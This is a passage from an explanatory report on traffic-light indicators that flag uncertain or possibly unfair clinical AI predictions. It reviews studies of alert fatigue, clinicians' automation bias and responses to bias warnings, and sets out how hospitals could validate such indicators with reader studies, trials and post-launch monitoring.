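Some resistance to alerts comes from the interruption itself. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and not wanting to deal with an unrelated alert first. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 found negative effects such as extra work and interruptions. In some hospitals, staff deliberately turned alarms off.

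But clinicians will probably stop heeding a colour that is usually wrong, even if it never interrupts them. The warnings in the chemical plant experiments were also colours on a screen, and participants learned to ignore the ones that were seldom right. A passive colour is easier to overlook than an alert that interrupts, particularly at the end of a long list of patients.

Ignoring a colour leaves no record. Hospitals can count overridden drug alerts because each override requires a click. To find out whether nurses respond to a red light, a hospital would have to check other evidence, such as whether they repeated the patient's observations within the hour.

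### What does amber ask for?

Red can come with a clear instruction, such as "do not use this prediction until a doctor has examined the patient", but amber often means only "use with caution". After seeing amber, the nurse looking after the woman with pneumonia could repeat her observations, ask a colleague, or feel less sure and do nothing different.

The lack of an instruction matters most when amber is common. Here is an invented ward with 1,000 predictions, of which 50 are wrong.

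| Colour | Predictions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 250 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Amber | 700 | 36 | 5.1% |
| Red | 50 | 12 | 24% |

Amber predictions are wrong 5.1% of the time, compared with 5.0% for all predictions, so the nurse learns almost nothing from an amber light that she didn't already know about the model. Yet 72% of all errors are amber, so staff who ignore amber miss most of the errors. At ten minutes per check, checking every amber prediction takes about 117 hours and covers 36 errors, or one for every 19 checks.

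The number of amber results depends on how the scores are distributed as well as on the cutoffs. Milvue Suite's "doubt" band for fractures is twice as wide as BoneView's, but it produced fewer doubt marks for each body part in the Zurich data, presumably because few of Milvue's scores fall in the middle. A designer therefore has to count the amber results on local patients before choosing the bands.

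Amber is useful if it has its own action, one that takes less work than the action for red and that staff have time to do every time. "Repeat the observations within the hour" could work on a ward with 20 ambers a day, but probably not on one with 200. If no action fits, the hospital would do better to use two colours and move the cutoff, because staff may treat amber as green anyway. It could still show the score to anyone who wants more detail.

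### Fewer warnings and what they cost

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists several remedies for alert fatigue, including grading alerts by severity, requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding serious ones, and using software that learns which to suppress. Single-site studies have found each of these feasible, but that is weak evidence that they would work elsewhere. With traffic-light indicators, a hospital could also limit the number of red lights, show a colour only when it changes what staff do, or withhold doubtful predictions.

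A hospital can cap the number of reds staff see. In the opening example, suppose it allows 40 reds instead of 125 and gives them to the least certain predictions, which include 16 of the 30 errors previously marked red. Now 40% of reds mark actual errors, but 34 of the 50 errors have no warning, up from 20.

If staff check nine in ten of the 40 reds under the budget, they check about 14 wrong predictions. They would check the same number of wrong predictions by checking 48% of the original 125 reds, so the budget helps them find more errors only if they would otherwise have checked fewer than about half of the reds.

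A fixed daily budget also fails when many predictions are wrong. If a faulty sensor makes 150 predictions wrong in one day, staff still see only 40 reds. It is safer to choose a cutoff that produces about 40 reds on a normal day and more when something goes wrong. A sudden increase would then alert the hospital to the fault.

Showing a colour only when it changes an action would remove redundant warnings. If a nurse has just examined the woman with pneumonia and called the doctor, a red light on her 12% prediction is redundant. But nurses often record examinations later, so the software may still show the light. A warning that is redundant for one doctor can also be new to another. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) found that switching off alerts for a whole hospital was problematic because doctors' knowledge of drugs and routine monitoring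 varied across the hospital.

Silencing repeated warnings is easier, but a patient's condition can change during an eight-hour silence. The software could bring the warning back early if the prediction or the vital signs changed by a set amount. Staff would also need a way to tell a silenced warning from a green light, or they might think the missing red meant the prediction had become reliable.

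With abstention, the system shows no prediction where it would have shown a red light. In the opening example, this keeps staff from following the 30 wrong predictions but also withholds the 95 correct ones, some of which may be warnings that a patient is about to deteriorate. The trade-off gets worse as the model improves. With only 10 errors in 1,000, the system would withhold 99 correct predictions to remove six wrong ones. The hospital also has to decide who will assess the patients without a prediction, since staff could easily take a blank space on a busy list to mean that nothing is wrong.

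## What do clinicians do when told that a model may be unfair to a patient?

Clinicians who take a red light seriously still have to decide how to respond, which is hardest when the light means that the model may be unfair to the patient's group. They could set the prediction aside, adjust it, order a test or ask a colleague, and each of these can help one patient and harm another.

No published trial appears to have shown clinicians a fairness warning for each patient and measured what they did next. In the survey *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, 583 of 941 academic physicians (62%) were concerned that AI could replicate human biases, but experiments on related questions are better evidence of how clinicians would respond to a warning.

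### A model trained on nobody like the patient

*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing a warning for individual patients. Thirty-two physicians chose between two treatments in 12 versions of one invented case, a 62-year-old man with multiple myeloma (a bone marrow cancer). They chose first after seeing the results of a simulated clinical trial, which favoured one of the treatments. They chose again after seeing a simulated AI model's predictions for this patient, and a third time after reading whether the training data had included similar patients and how the model had performed on outside data.

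In four versions, the man also had chronic kidney disease, and the physicians read that the training data had included nobody like him. Their confidence in their choice and their ratings of the model's reliability fell in all four.

The physicians' choice of treatment changed less. In one version, the model predicted no survival benefit from the treatment that the trial favoured, and 23 of the 32 physicians switched to the alternative. Only three changed their choice after the warning. In another version, the model also predicted more side effects from the alternative, and nine changed their choice after the warning. That decision was closer, which may have made it easier to reverse.

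Physicians readily followed the model before they knew anything about its quality, which Hussain and colleagues see as a sign of automation bias. It is less clear that they were wrong to keep following it after the warning, because the trial had excluded patients as frail as this man and the physicians had no better evidence. They also had to pick one of the two treatments and could not ask for a test or a colleague's opinion. Twenty-nine of the 32 physicians were still in training.

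The warning also appeared alongside the model's results on outside data, which may have weakened the warning's effect. One physician took it "as a disclaimer and not a big deal since it had good performance". The same physician felt more confident because the system was open about its limits, so a fairness warning could even reassure some users.

### Explanations that gave the bias away

In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice a bias if the AI's explanations revealed it. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states took part. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed the patients for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two descriptions came without AI predictions, to measure unaided accuracy.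 Of the clinicians, 226 saw explanations with the AI's predictions.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw ordinary predictions with explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when the predictions were systematically biased. Explanations did not prevent this drop. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations for the biased predictions highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

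To benefit from such an explanation, a clinician has to recognise that bone density is irrelevant, suspect the model's predictions for older patients, and then find the right diagnosis without the model's help. The trial is good evidence that clinicians can't be relied on to discover a bias for themselves. It doesn't show how they would respond to an explicit warning, because the explanations did not state outright that the model was biased.

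Some biases might not show up in an explanation. In Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data*, Jenna Wiens, one of the trial's senior authors, describes a dataset in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on it could learn that women are at lower risk. Its explanation might then highlight the heart, where a cardiologist would look, even though its predicted probability of heart failure is too low.

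### Biased advice as an instruction or a description

The wording of biased advice can affect whether clinicians adopt the bias. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians to read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency. The clinicians had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to send the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied his race and religion.

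One group had no AI. The others saw suggestions from an unbiased model or from a biased one that more often recommended calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. Some clinicians saw suggestions worded as instructions ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw them worded as descriptions ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, where 1 means no effect. The last column shows how much the model's suggestion to call the police raised the odds that clinicians did so.

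| Advice | African-American, compared with Caucasian | Muslim, compared with no religion mentioned | Effect of a police suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased description | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased description | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Clinicians showed no clear bias without AI. When the AI gave biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police rose by about half for both African-American and Muslim men. Biased descriptions from the AI created no clear disparity.

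The last column provides the strongest evidence that wording matters, because clinicians followed biased instructions much more than biased descriptions. The difference between the odds ratios for race, 1.54 and 1.12, could be due to chance. Adam and colleagues stated each man's race and religion in the text, and they acknowledge that subtler cues, such as a name or a voice, might have revealed bias even without AI.

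These clinicians received no warning about bias, but the result may also apply to how warnings are worded. The instruction "Take an arterial blood sample" would probably get more nurses to act than the description "Oxygen reading may be too high in darker skin". That is an advantage if the warning is right, but the description makes it easier for the nurse to disagree if the warning is wrong.

### Explicit warnings to people without medical training

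*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested an explicit warning on lay people, who classified invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them and was always wrong about samples with one mix of cells, much as a biased model can be wrong about one group of patients. Some participants first read that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations".

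The table shows how often participants misclassified samples with that mix.

| | No warning | Warning | Never had AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 participants, with AI | 30% | 17% | – |
| 243 participants, with AI | 35% | 32% | 4% |
| The same 243, after the AI was switched off | 24% | 15% | 6% |

The warning roughly halved these errors in the first experiment but made almost no difference in the second while people were using the AI. Even with the warning, people who had AI advice made far more errors than those who worked alone.

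This warning did not identify the faulty samples or the direction of the error. It could still help because anyone who looked carefully could see which colour predominated. A doctor who reads a 12% risk of deterioration cannot check it as easily.

People can also accept a bias after learning about it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), lay participants judged applicants with help from an AI biased by gender or by a feature linked to gender. Some corrected for the bias after the researchers disclosed it, but others kept following the AI. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

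A bias warning can also make people less likely to trust a fair model, as happened in an experiment by Gaba and colleagues that Vicente and Matute cite. A fairness indicator that wrongly shows red could have the same effect on clinicians.

### The same red for opposite errors

Suppose doctors order a scan for a blood clot in the lung when a patient's risk is at least 5%. For a certain group of patients, the model at one hospital estimates half the true risk and misses more clots, while the model at another estimates twice the true risk and flags too many patients. Both hospitals show a red fairness light for everyone in the group.

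| Stated risk | True risk if the model halves it | True risk if the model doubles it |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8%, so scan | 2%, so don't scan |
| 8% | 16%, so scan | 4%, so don't scan |

Doctors should order a scan when the stated risk is at least 2.5% at the first hospital and at least 10% at the second, but they can't tell from the red light which threshold applies.

A doctor who guesses the direction of the model's error wrongly ends up further from the true risk than one who ignores the light. At the second hospital, a stated risk of 4% means a true risk of 2%. If a doctor there assumes that the model misses disease and doubles the stated risk, the new estimate of 8% is four times the true risk instead of twice.

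The size of the error matters too. If the stated risk were 4% and the true risk were 4.4%, the patient still wouldn't need a scan, so the warning would be irrelevant to the decision.

A hospital may know whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk, but that information is lost if the designer turns the light red whenever predicted and observed risks differ widely on average, whichever is higher. Other measures, such as a gap in the area under the curve, don't include the direction of the error at all. A plain red light therefore doesn't give clinicians the answers to the questions in the checklist by Abdelqader and colleagues, which cover false positives, false negatives and who is harmed by each.

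### What each response does to the patient

Suppose the AI's 12% prediction for the woman with pneumonia has a red light beside it that means only "less reliable for Black patients". A nurse who therefore ignores the prediction may still be reassured by the same oxygen reading that the AI used.

Clinicians' unaided judgement can also be less accurate for the same patient groups as the model's predictions. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed photographs of skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians. Without AI, both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The gap was seven points among primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients. Adam and colleagues found no such disparity among clinicians working without AI, so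 a hospital would have to check its own staff before assuming either result.

A doctor could instead adjust the 12%. Raising it would be right for the woman because of the oximeter error. But a doctor who had heard that the model overestimates risk in Black patients might lower it to 6% and leave her for the night. Clinicians sometimes follow AI advice in part. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while using AI recommendations for treating sepsis. Some ignored the recommendations, and others followed only parts of them. It is unknown how this partial reliance affects treatment.

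Extra testing helps only if it is the right test, and a plain red light doesn't show which test that is. In the study by Groh and colleagues, dermatologists were more likely to recommend biopsies for two common, non-life-threatening conditions when the patient had dark skin, but less likely to recommend them for a rare skin lymphoma that can be fatal. An unspecific warning could increase unnecessary biopsies without finding more cases of the lymphoma.

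A second opinion helps if the second person knows more or has better information. Primary care physicians were 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist. That was reasonable, since dermatologists included the correct diagnosis among their first three suggestions for 38% of images, compared with 19% for primary care physicians. But the dermatologists' leading diagnosis was also five percentage points less accurate on dark skin. A second opinion also takes time, and the woman with pneumonia might deteriorate while waiting for it.

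### A fair model can still help unequally

Groh and colleagues also gave the physicians AI suggestions, which the physicians could add to their own diagnoses. One version of the AI was right for 47% of images, with very similar accuracy across skin tones. The researchers made a second version, right for 84%, by correcting a random 65% of the first version's errors.

AI support raised the accuracy of both dermatologists and primary care physicians by more than a third, but it widened the gap in primary care physicians' accuracy between patients with light skin and patients with dark skin. A fairness light based on the model's accuracy would have been green for all these patients.

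This is surprising, because equally good advice should narrow the gap if physicians accept it equally often. In an invented example, physicians alone correctly diagnose 20% of images of light skin and 16% of images of dark skin. The AI is correct on 47% of the images the physicians get wrong, and they accept 60% of those correct suggestions. Their accuracy rises to 43% on light skin and 40% on dark skin, so the gap shrinks from four points to three. If they instead accept 50% of the correct suggestions on dark skin, accuracy there rises to 36%, and the gap grows to seven points.

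Physicians in the real experiment may therefore have rejected more correct suggestions on dark skin. Or the AI's correct suggestions for dark skin may more often have repeated diagnoses the physicians had already made. In either case, the problem would lie in how the advice and the physicians' judgement combined, and could not be detected by auditing the model alone.

### What a flagged group could lose

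A model can be less accurate for one group and still help that group. Suppose staff working alone recognise 60% of deteriorations in time, whatever the patient's group. With the model, they recognise 80% in most patients and 72% in one group, for which the model is less accurate. The hospital then shows a red fairness light for everyone in that group.

| Staff who set the flagged predictions aside | Deteriorations recognised in the flagged group | Gap from other patients |
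|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 8 points |
| Half | 66% | 14 points |
| All | 60% | 20 points |

If all staff respond to the warning by ignoring the model, the gap more than doubles. To decide whether to ignore the model, a doctor needs to know if it improves on their own judgement for this group, which a comparison between groups doesn't show.

Ignoring a biased model can also be the right choice. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes an idealised clinician who is right for 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients, and an algorithm with the reverse pattern. If the clinician follows the algorithm for Black patients and ignores it for white patients, accuracy is 90% for both groups. A red light on the algorithm's predictions for white patients would help, because the clinician is more accurate than the algorithm for that group.

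A hospital could withhold predictions for a flagged group instead of warning clinicians that those predictions may be unfair. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who had ordinary AI support with clinicians whose AI withheld some predictions. Withholding reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. If the system withheld predictions mainly for one group, most of the extra missed cases could be in that group.

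There is still a strong case for disclosure. Clinicians can't correct for a bias they don't know about, and in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than ordinary ones raised it. Vicente and Matute point out that the EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to understand the systems' limitations. Hussain and colleagues argue that specific statements about training data can adjust trust in ways that generic explanations do not, although in their experiment confidence changed more than treatment did.

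A warning beside the prediction should give the direction and rough size of the error, as well as a reason and an action, for example "Patients like this have deteriorated about twice as often as predicted." If the hospital knows only that the model performs worse for a group, that information is more useful to the people who choose and repair the model than to a bedside nurse. If staff do better without the model in that group, the hospital should stop showing them its predictions for those patients, because many staff would follow them despite a warning.

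## How could an indicator be validated against what clinicians do?

Even a warning that gives the direction and cause of an error can fail if staff misread it or have no time to act on it. A hospital can check an indicator in four stages. Each costs more than the one before, so it makes sense to drop an indicator that fails an early stage.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
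| Test on past patients | Whether the colours match the model's errors, overall and in each group | Whether the light works on live data |
| Silent run | How many lights of each colour staff would see, and whether late or missing data change them | Whether staff would use the light well |
| Reader study | Whether the light changes decisions when the advice is right and when it is wrong | Whether the effect lasts on a busy ward |
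| Randomised trial in care | Whether patients do better | Which part of the display made the difference |

### Do the colours match the errors?

The test on past patients needs people whose data were not used to build the model or choose the cutoffs, preferably from a later year or another hospital. If the model gives a yes-or-no answer, such as "fracture", researchers count the wrong answers in each colour. If it gives a risk, they compare the average stated risk in each colour with the share of patients in that colour who deteriorated. In this invented example, the average stated risk in each colour is the same for Black patients as for everyone else.

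| Colour | Average stated risk | All patients who deteriorated | Black patients who deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Amber | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Red | 12% | 22% | 23% |

Overall, the light works as intended, since the stated risk is accurate for green patients and least accurate for red ones. But Black patients with a green light deteriorate almost twice as often as predicted, which the pulse oximeter error could cause. The red figures are nearly the same for both groups, so researchers who checked only the red lights would miss the fault. They should also check patients with low, medium and high stated risks separately, in case errors cancel out within a colour.

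In a silent run, the software calculates a light for every patient on the ward but doesn't display it. The hospital can then find problems that don't show up in old records, such as a blood result that arrives an hour late and changes the colour. It can also count the amber and red lights on an ordinary night shift. If staff already see the model's predictions, the hospital can measure how often they follow wrong predictions without a light. A useful light has to lower that rate.

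### A reader study with six arms

In a reader study, clinicians judge the records of past patients whose outcomes the researchers know. For the deterioration model, each doctor might read 100 records. For each one, the doctor estimates the patient's risk and decides whether to ask for an urgent review, then sees the AI's advice and makes a final decision.

Without the first judgement, researchers can't tell a doctor who followed the AI from one who had already reached the same answer. But asking for it may change the final decision, because people who have committed to an answer can be reluctant to abandon it. Doctors on a ward wouldn't normally have to give one either. Researchers could therefore show the advice immediately for a random third of the records and check whether the light has a similar effect in those cases.

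The researchers randomly assign each doctor to one of six displays. Doctors keep the same display throughout, because what they learn from one could affect how they use another.

| Display beside the AI's advice | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| No indicator | Shows how often doctors follow right and wrong advice without a light |
| Uncertainty light | Tests a warning about the individual prediction |
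| Fairness light | Tests a warning about the model's record in the patient's group |
| Both lights | Shows whether fairness adds anything to uncertainty |
| One composite light | Shows what doctors lose or gain when the two become one |
| Light unrelated to error | Shows whether colour alone changes decisions |

The unrelated light shows the same number of greens, ambers and reds as the composite, but the software assigns them at random. If doctors still follow green advice more often than red, they are responding to the colour itself, because it carries no information. A composite that does no better than this random light is not useful, even if doctors respond to it. The doctors can't know during the study that their light is random, so an ethics committee would have to approve this and the researchers would have to explain it afterwards.

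The AI should be wrong as often in the study as on the ward, for example in 10% of its advice. Doctors who see an AI fail half the time will learn to distrust it, so their response to a red light may not show how they would treat a mostly reliable model. Researchers often risk this because they are tempted to include more errors to collect more data on over-reliance. The study should also use errors that the real model made, with the colours that the real indicator gave them, because invented errors may be easier to spot and a designer can't invent a realistic case of a green light for a wrong prediction.

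*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* warns that the choice of records can strongly affect how often participants agree with an AI and how much they seem to trust it. That study deliberately used cases in which the AI's treatment differed from what most clinicians had done. This suits a study of disagreement, but it would exaggerate how often a ward doctor has to choose between the AI's treatment and the usual one. A random sample of admissions avoids this. Doctors also shouldn't learn the outcome after each record, because on a ward they would seldom find out so quickly.

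### What to measure

The main results are the rates of over-reliance (the share of wrong advice that doctors follow) and under-reliance (the share of right advice that they reject). Researchers should report both for each colour, especially over-reliance on wrong predictions marked green. A stricter measure of over-reliance counts only doctors who were initially right and then switched to the AI's wrong answer.

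Adding together cases of over-reliance (trusting an incorrect AI) and cases of rejecting a correct AI can be misleading. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an AI agent with a version of the same model that lacked the agent's abilities. It counted physicians as trusting an AI in a case if they ranked it first for reliance. Physicians over-relied on the agent in 49 cases and on the other version in 67, and they rejected a correct AI in 5 and 37 cases respectively. The combined total was 54 for the agent and 104 for the other version, but almost two-thirds of that difference came from physicians accepting more correct answers. The smaller difference in over-reliance is more useful to a hospital worried about automation bias. The study's rankings are also weaker evidence than treatment decisions would be.

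Overall accuracy can mislead too, because it treats all mistakes as equal. In this invented example, a missed deterioration does as much harm as the burden of 50 reviews, and a false alarm does as much harm as the burden of two reviews.

| Per 1,000 readings | No light | With light |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deteriorations | 20 | 26 |
| False alarms | 60 | 40 |
| Correct decisions | 92.0% | 93.4% |
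| Harm, in reviews | 1,120 | 1,380 |

Doctors make fewer mistakes with the traffic-light indicator, but the harm rises by 23% because more of their mistakes are missed deteriorations. Researchers should set the harm value for each type of mistake before they see the results, or they could choose values that favour the indicator.

The study should also record decision time for each colour, because a useful light might save time on green cases and add time on red ones, and the average could stay the same. It should compare all these measures between patient groups, because a light could reduce over-reliance overall and still widen the gap in missed cases between Black and white patients.

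### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Two doctors can make equally many mistakes for different reasons. One uses the AI too little, while the other uses it often enough but can't tell its good advice from its bad advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, developed a way to separate these problems. They look at the cases in which the AI disagreed with the person's first judgement:

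reliance level = P(final decision = AI's advice | AI's advice ≠ first judgement)

They then compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often the AI and the person are right in each kind of case and always makes the better choice. Suppose a doctor and an AI each make a yes-or-no decision on 1,000 patients. They agree on 800 and are right about 780 of those. They disagree on the other 200, and the light is green for 100 of these and red for 100. The AI is right in 90 of the green disagreements and 30 of the red ones, and the doctor is right in the rest.

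Always following the AI gives 780 + 120 = 900 correct decisions, and always keeping the first judgement gives 860. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on green and rejects it on red, which gives 780 + 90 + 70 = 940. So using both sources well is worth 40 more correct decisions than using the better one alone. Guo and colleagues use that gain as the unit for measuring two losses:

reliance loss = (ideal score − best possible score at the doctor's reliance level) ÷ gain

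discrimination loss = (best possible score at that level − doctor's actual score) ÷ gain

The table shows average results for two doctors. Doctor A follows the AI in 25 disagreements, all with a green indicator. Doctor B follows it in 100, half with a green indicator and half with a red one.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 12.5% | 50% |
| Correct decisions | 880 | 880 |
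| Best possible at that reliance level | 880 | 940 |
| Reliance loss | 1.5 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 1.5 |

Doctor A chooses well when to follow the AI but would gain from using it more, so evidence of the AI's accuracy might help. Doctor B already follows the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker would but ignores the colours, so telling Doctor B to trust it more or less would not solve the problem. The main purpose of a traffic light is to reduce discrimination loss. If only the reliance loss falls, a statement of the AI's overall accuracy might have worked as well.

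The distinction changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people follow the AI too readily. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people followed it too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions.

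In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also using their judgement. A reader study therefore needs a task in which doctors can catch some of the AI's errors. A third reanalysis, on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, found that people did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no, which is a reason to record both the doctor's risk estimate and the decision.

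The ideal score is hard to estimate when every record is different. A computer that knew the outcomes could pick the right answer each time, but no real decision-maker could. Guo and colleagues treat that perfect score as an upper limit and calculate a lower one by grouping similar cases. In a study of traffic-light indicators, the colours would be a simple way to group cases. The framework also assumes people choose either the AI's answer or their own, so researchers would have to extend it to cover doctors who settle on something in between.

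### A single number for bias towards the AI

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, proposed a trust coefficient that needs no first judgement. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one set of answers tells you about another:

trust coefficient = (information shared by human decisions and AI predictions ÷ time) ÷ (information shared by human decisions and true answers ÷ time)

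A value above 1 means that people's decisions follow the AI more closely than they follow the truth. Suppose an AI is right for 90% of 1,000 patients, yes and no are equally common, and mistakes are spread evenly between them. A doctor who agrees with the AI in 95% of cases and is right in 88% follows 85 of the 100 wrong predictions and has a coefficient of 0.71 ÷ 0.47, or about 1.5. A second doctor, who agrees with the AI in 85% of cases and is right in 92%, follows only 15 of them and has a coefficient of about 0.65.

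The coefficient is a convenient summary, but it depends on the AI's accuracy. Someone who copies every prediction scores 1.9 if the AI is right 90% of the time and 1.1 if it is right 99% of the time, so a hospital can't use it to compare staff who work with different models. Schmidt and Biessmann also want it to reflect how long people take, but the time cancels out if the same average appears in both halves of the formula. Separate figures for over-reliance, under-reliance and time are more informative.

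### Why trust ratings are not enough

Asking clinicians how far they trust the AI with and without the light would be much cheaper than observing their decisions. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that the aim should be to avoid both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust, instead of raising trust whether or not it is warranted. A researcher could try to measure this by checking whether trust ratings fall when the advice is wrong, but people can give a lower rating and still follow the advice.

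In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to judge AI recommendations for 21 invented patients each. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it from 1 to 7 for trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether the recommendation was right, and gained or lost points.

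After adjusting for other factors, the average of the three ratings was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones. Yet participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also rejected 112 of the 680 right ones, counting unrecorded decisions as rejections. There were 50 unrecorded decisions, most of them about right recommendations.

In one of the two sets of cases, the average rating fell from 5.38 for the last recommendation before the first error to 3.56 for the first wrong one, but 16 of the 34 participants still accepted the wrong one. A researcher who had only the ratings might have concluded that people had noticed the error and avoided it.

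The 50% acceptance rate may not apply to real wards. The AI was right for only ten of the 21 patients, and participants could learn this from the feedback. They came from a paid online panel, and their professions were self-reported. They also gave no diagnosis of their own, so nobody knows how often they would have made the same mistakes without AI. These weaknesses don't affect the main lesson, because the ratings and the decisions came from the same people looking at the same recommendations.

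Trust ratings can also rise for reasons unrelated to whether the AI is right. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, had 275 Spanish healthcare professionals rate 16 scenarios that differed in eight features. A familiar interface (0.71), agreement within the team (0.64) and explainability (0.63) had large effects on trust, while the AI's stated accuracy had a small effect (0.10).

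Features of how the AI worked and was used accounted for 80% of the total effect, and accuracy and other outcomes accounted for 20%. Part of the difference comes from the design, which included five features of how the AI worked and was used but only three outcomes. The size of each effect also depends on how widely the feature varied between scenarios, so accuracy might have mattered more if some of the AIs had been very inaccurate.

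Still, the result is a warning for anyone testing traffic lights. Everyone knows what green, amber and red mean, so the display could raise trust even if its colours were random. Comparing it with the unrelated light would reveal this. Ríos-Díaz also found that age, profession and other background details explained very little of people's initial trust. Researchers therefore can't rely on matching the arms by such details, and need to randomly assign plenty of doctors to each arm.

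### How many readings are enough?

Only decisions about wrong advice count towards over-reliance, so the study has to be large. The usual formula for comparing two rates is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *n* is the number of wrong-advice decisions in each arm, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of over-reliance in the two arms. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one when none exists.

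| Change in over-reliance | Wrong-advice decisions per arm | Readings per arm if 10% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 30% | 353 | 3,530 |
| 40% to 35% | about 1,470 | about 14,700 |
| 40% to 50% | 385 | 3,850 |

A false green might cause harm such as a rise from 40% to 50%. If only half of the errors are green, the study needs twice as many readings to detect that rise, or 7,700 per arm.

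If each doctor reads 100 records, ten of them with wrong advice, each arm needs 36 doctors to reach 3,530 readings. But ten decisions by one doctor provide less information than ten by different doctors, because some people accept most advice and others very little. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of wrong-advice decisions per doctor and *ρ* is how alike one doctor's decisions are. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each arm needs 68 doctors and six arms need 408. A hospital group that couldn't recruit that many might keep only four arms (no indicator, both lights, the composite and the unrelated light), which need 272 doctors.

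The errors must also vary. If all the doctors see the same ten wrong predictions, the study measures how people respond to those ten, however many doctors take part. Drawing a different sample of records for each doctor is better.

Comparisons between patient groups need even more data. If a group makes up 10% of patients, each arm has only about 35 decisions in which the AI's advice for that group was wrong, and an over-reliance rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Researchers can include more patients from that group, as long as they keep the AI's error rate within the group realistic.

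### A randomised trial on the wards

A light that works in a reader study can still fail on a ward where staff are busy and have several screens to watch. In a randomised trial, staff on some wards would see the AI's predictions with the light, and staff on other wards would see the predictions alone. Comparing wards that have the light with wards that have no AI would mix up the effects of the light and the model. Randomising wards is better than randomising patients, because a nurse who learns from the lights on some patients may treat the others differently.

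The main outcome could be the share of deteriorations to which staff respond too late. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% requires about 900 deteriorations in each arm. If 7% of patients deteriorate, each arm needs about 12,900 patients, before allowing for similarities between patients on the same ward. The trial should also count unnecessary reviews and compare late responses between patient groups.

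Because of these numbers, the reader study has to come first. A hospital can't afford a trial of every possible display, and a small trial that finds no difference could miss a real benefit or harm.

### Monitoring after launch

A successful trial shows only that the indicator worked with the model, patients and staff at the time, so the hospital has to keep checking it. Each month it could count the lights of each colour, the errors among greens, and how often staff acted on reds. Suppose the trial found that 1% of green predictions were wrong, and the ward has 800 greens a month. About eight errors a month would be normal. Chance alone would produce 16 or more in fewer than one month in 100, so the hospital should investigate if it sees that many.

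For a small group with 40 greens a month, the hospital would expect about five errors a year, and a doubled error rate could easily go unnoticed. The hospital could combine its figures with those of other hospitals that use the same model and cutoffs.

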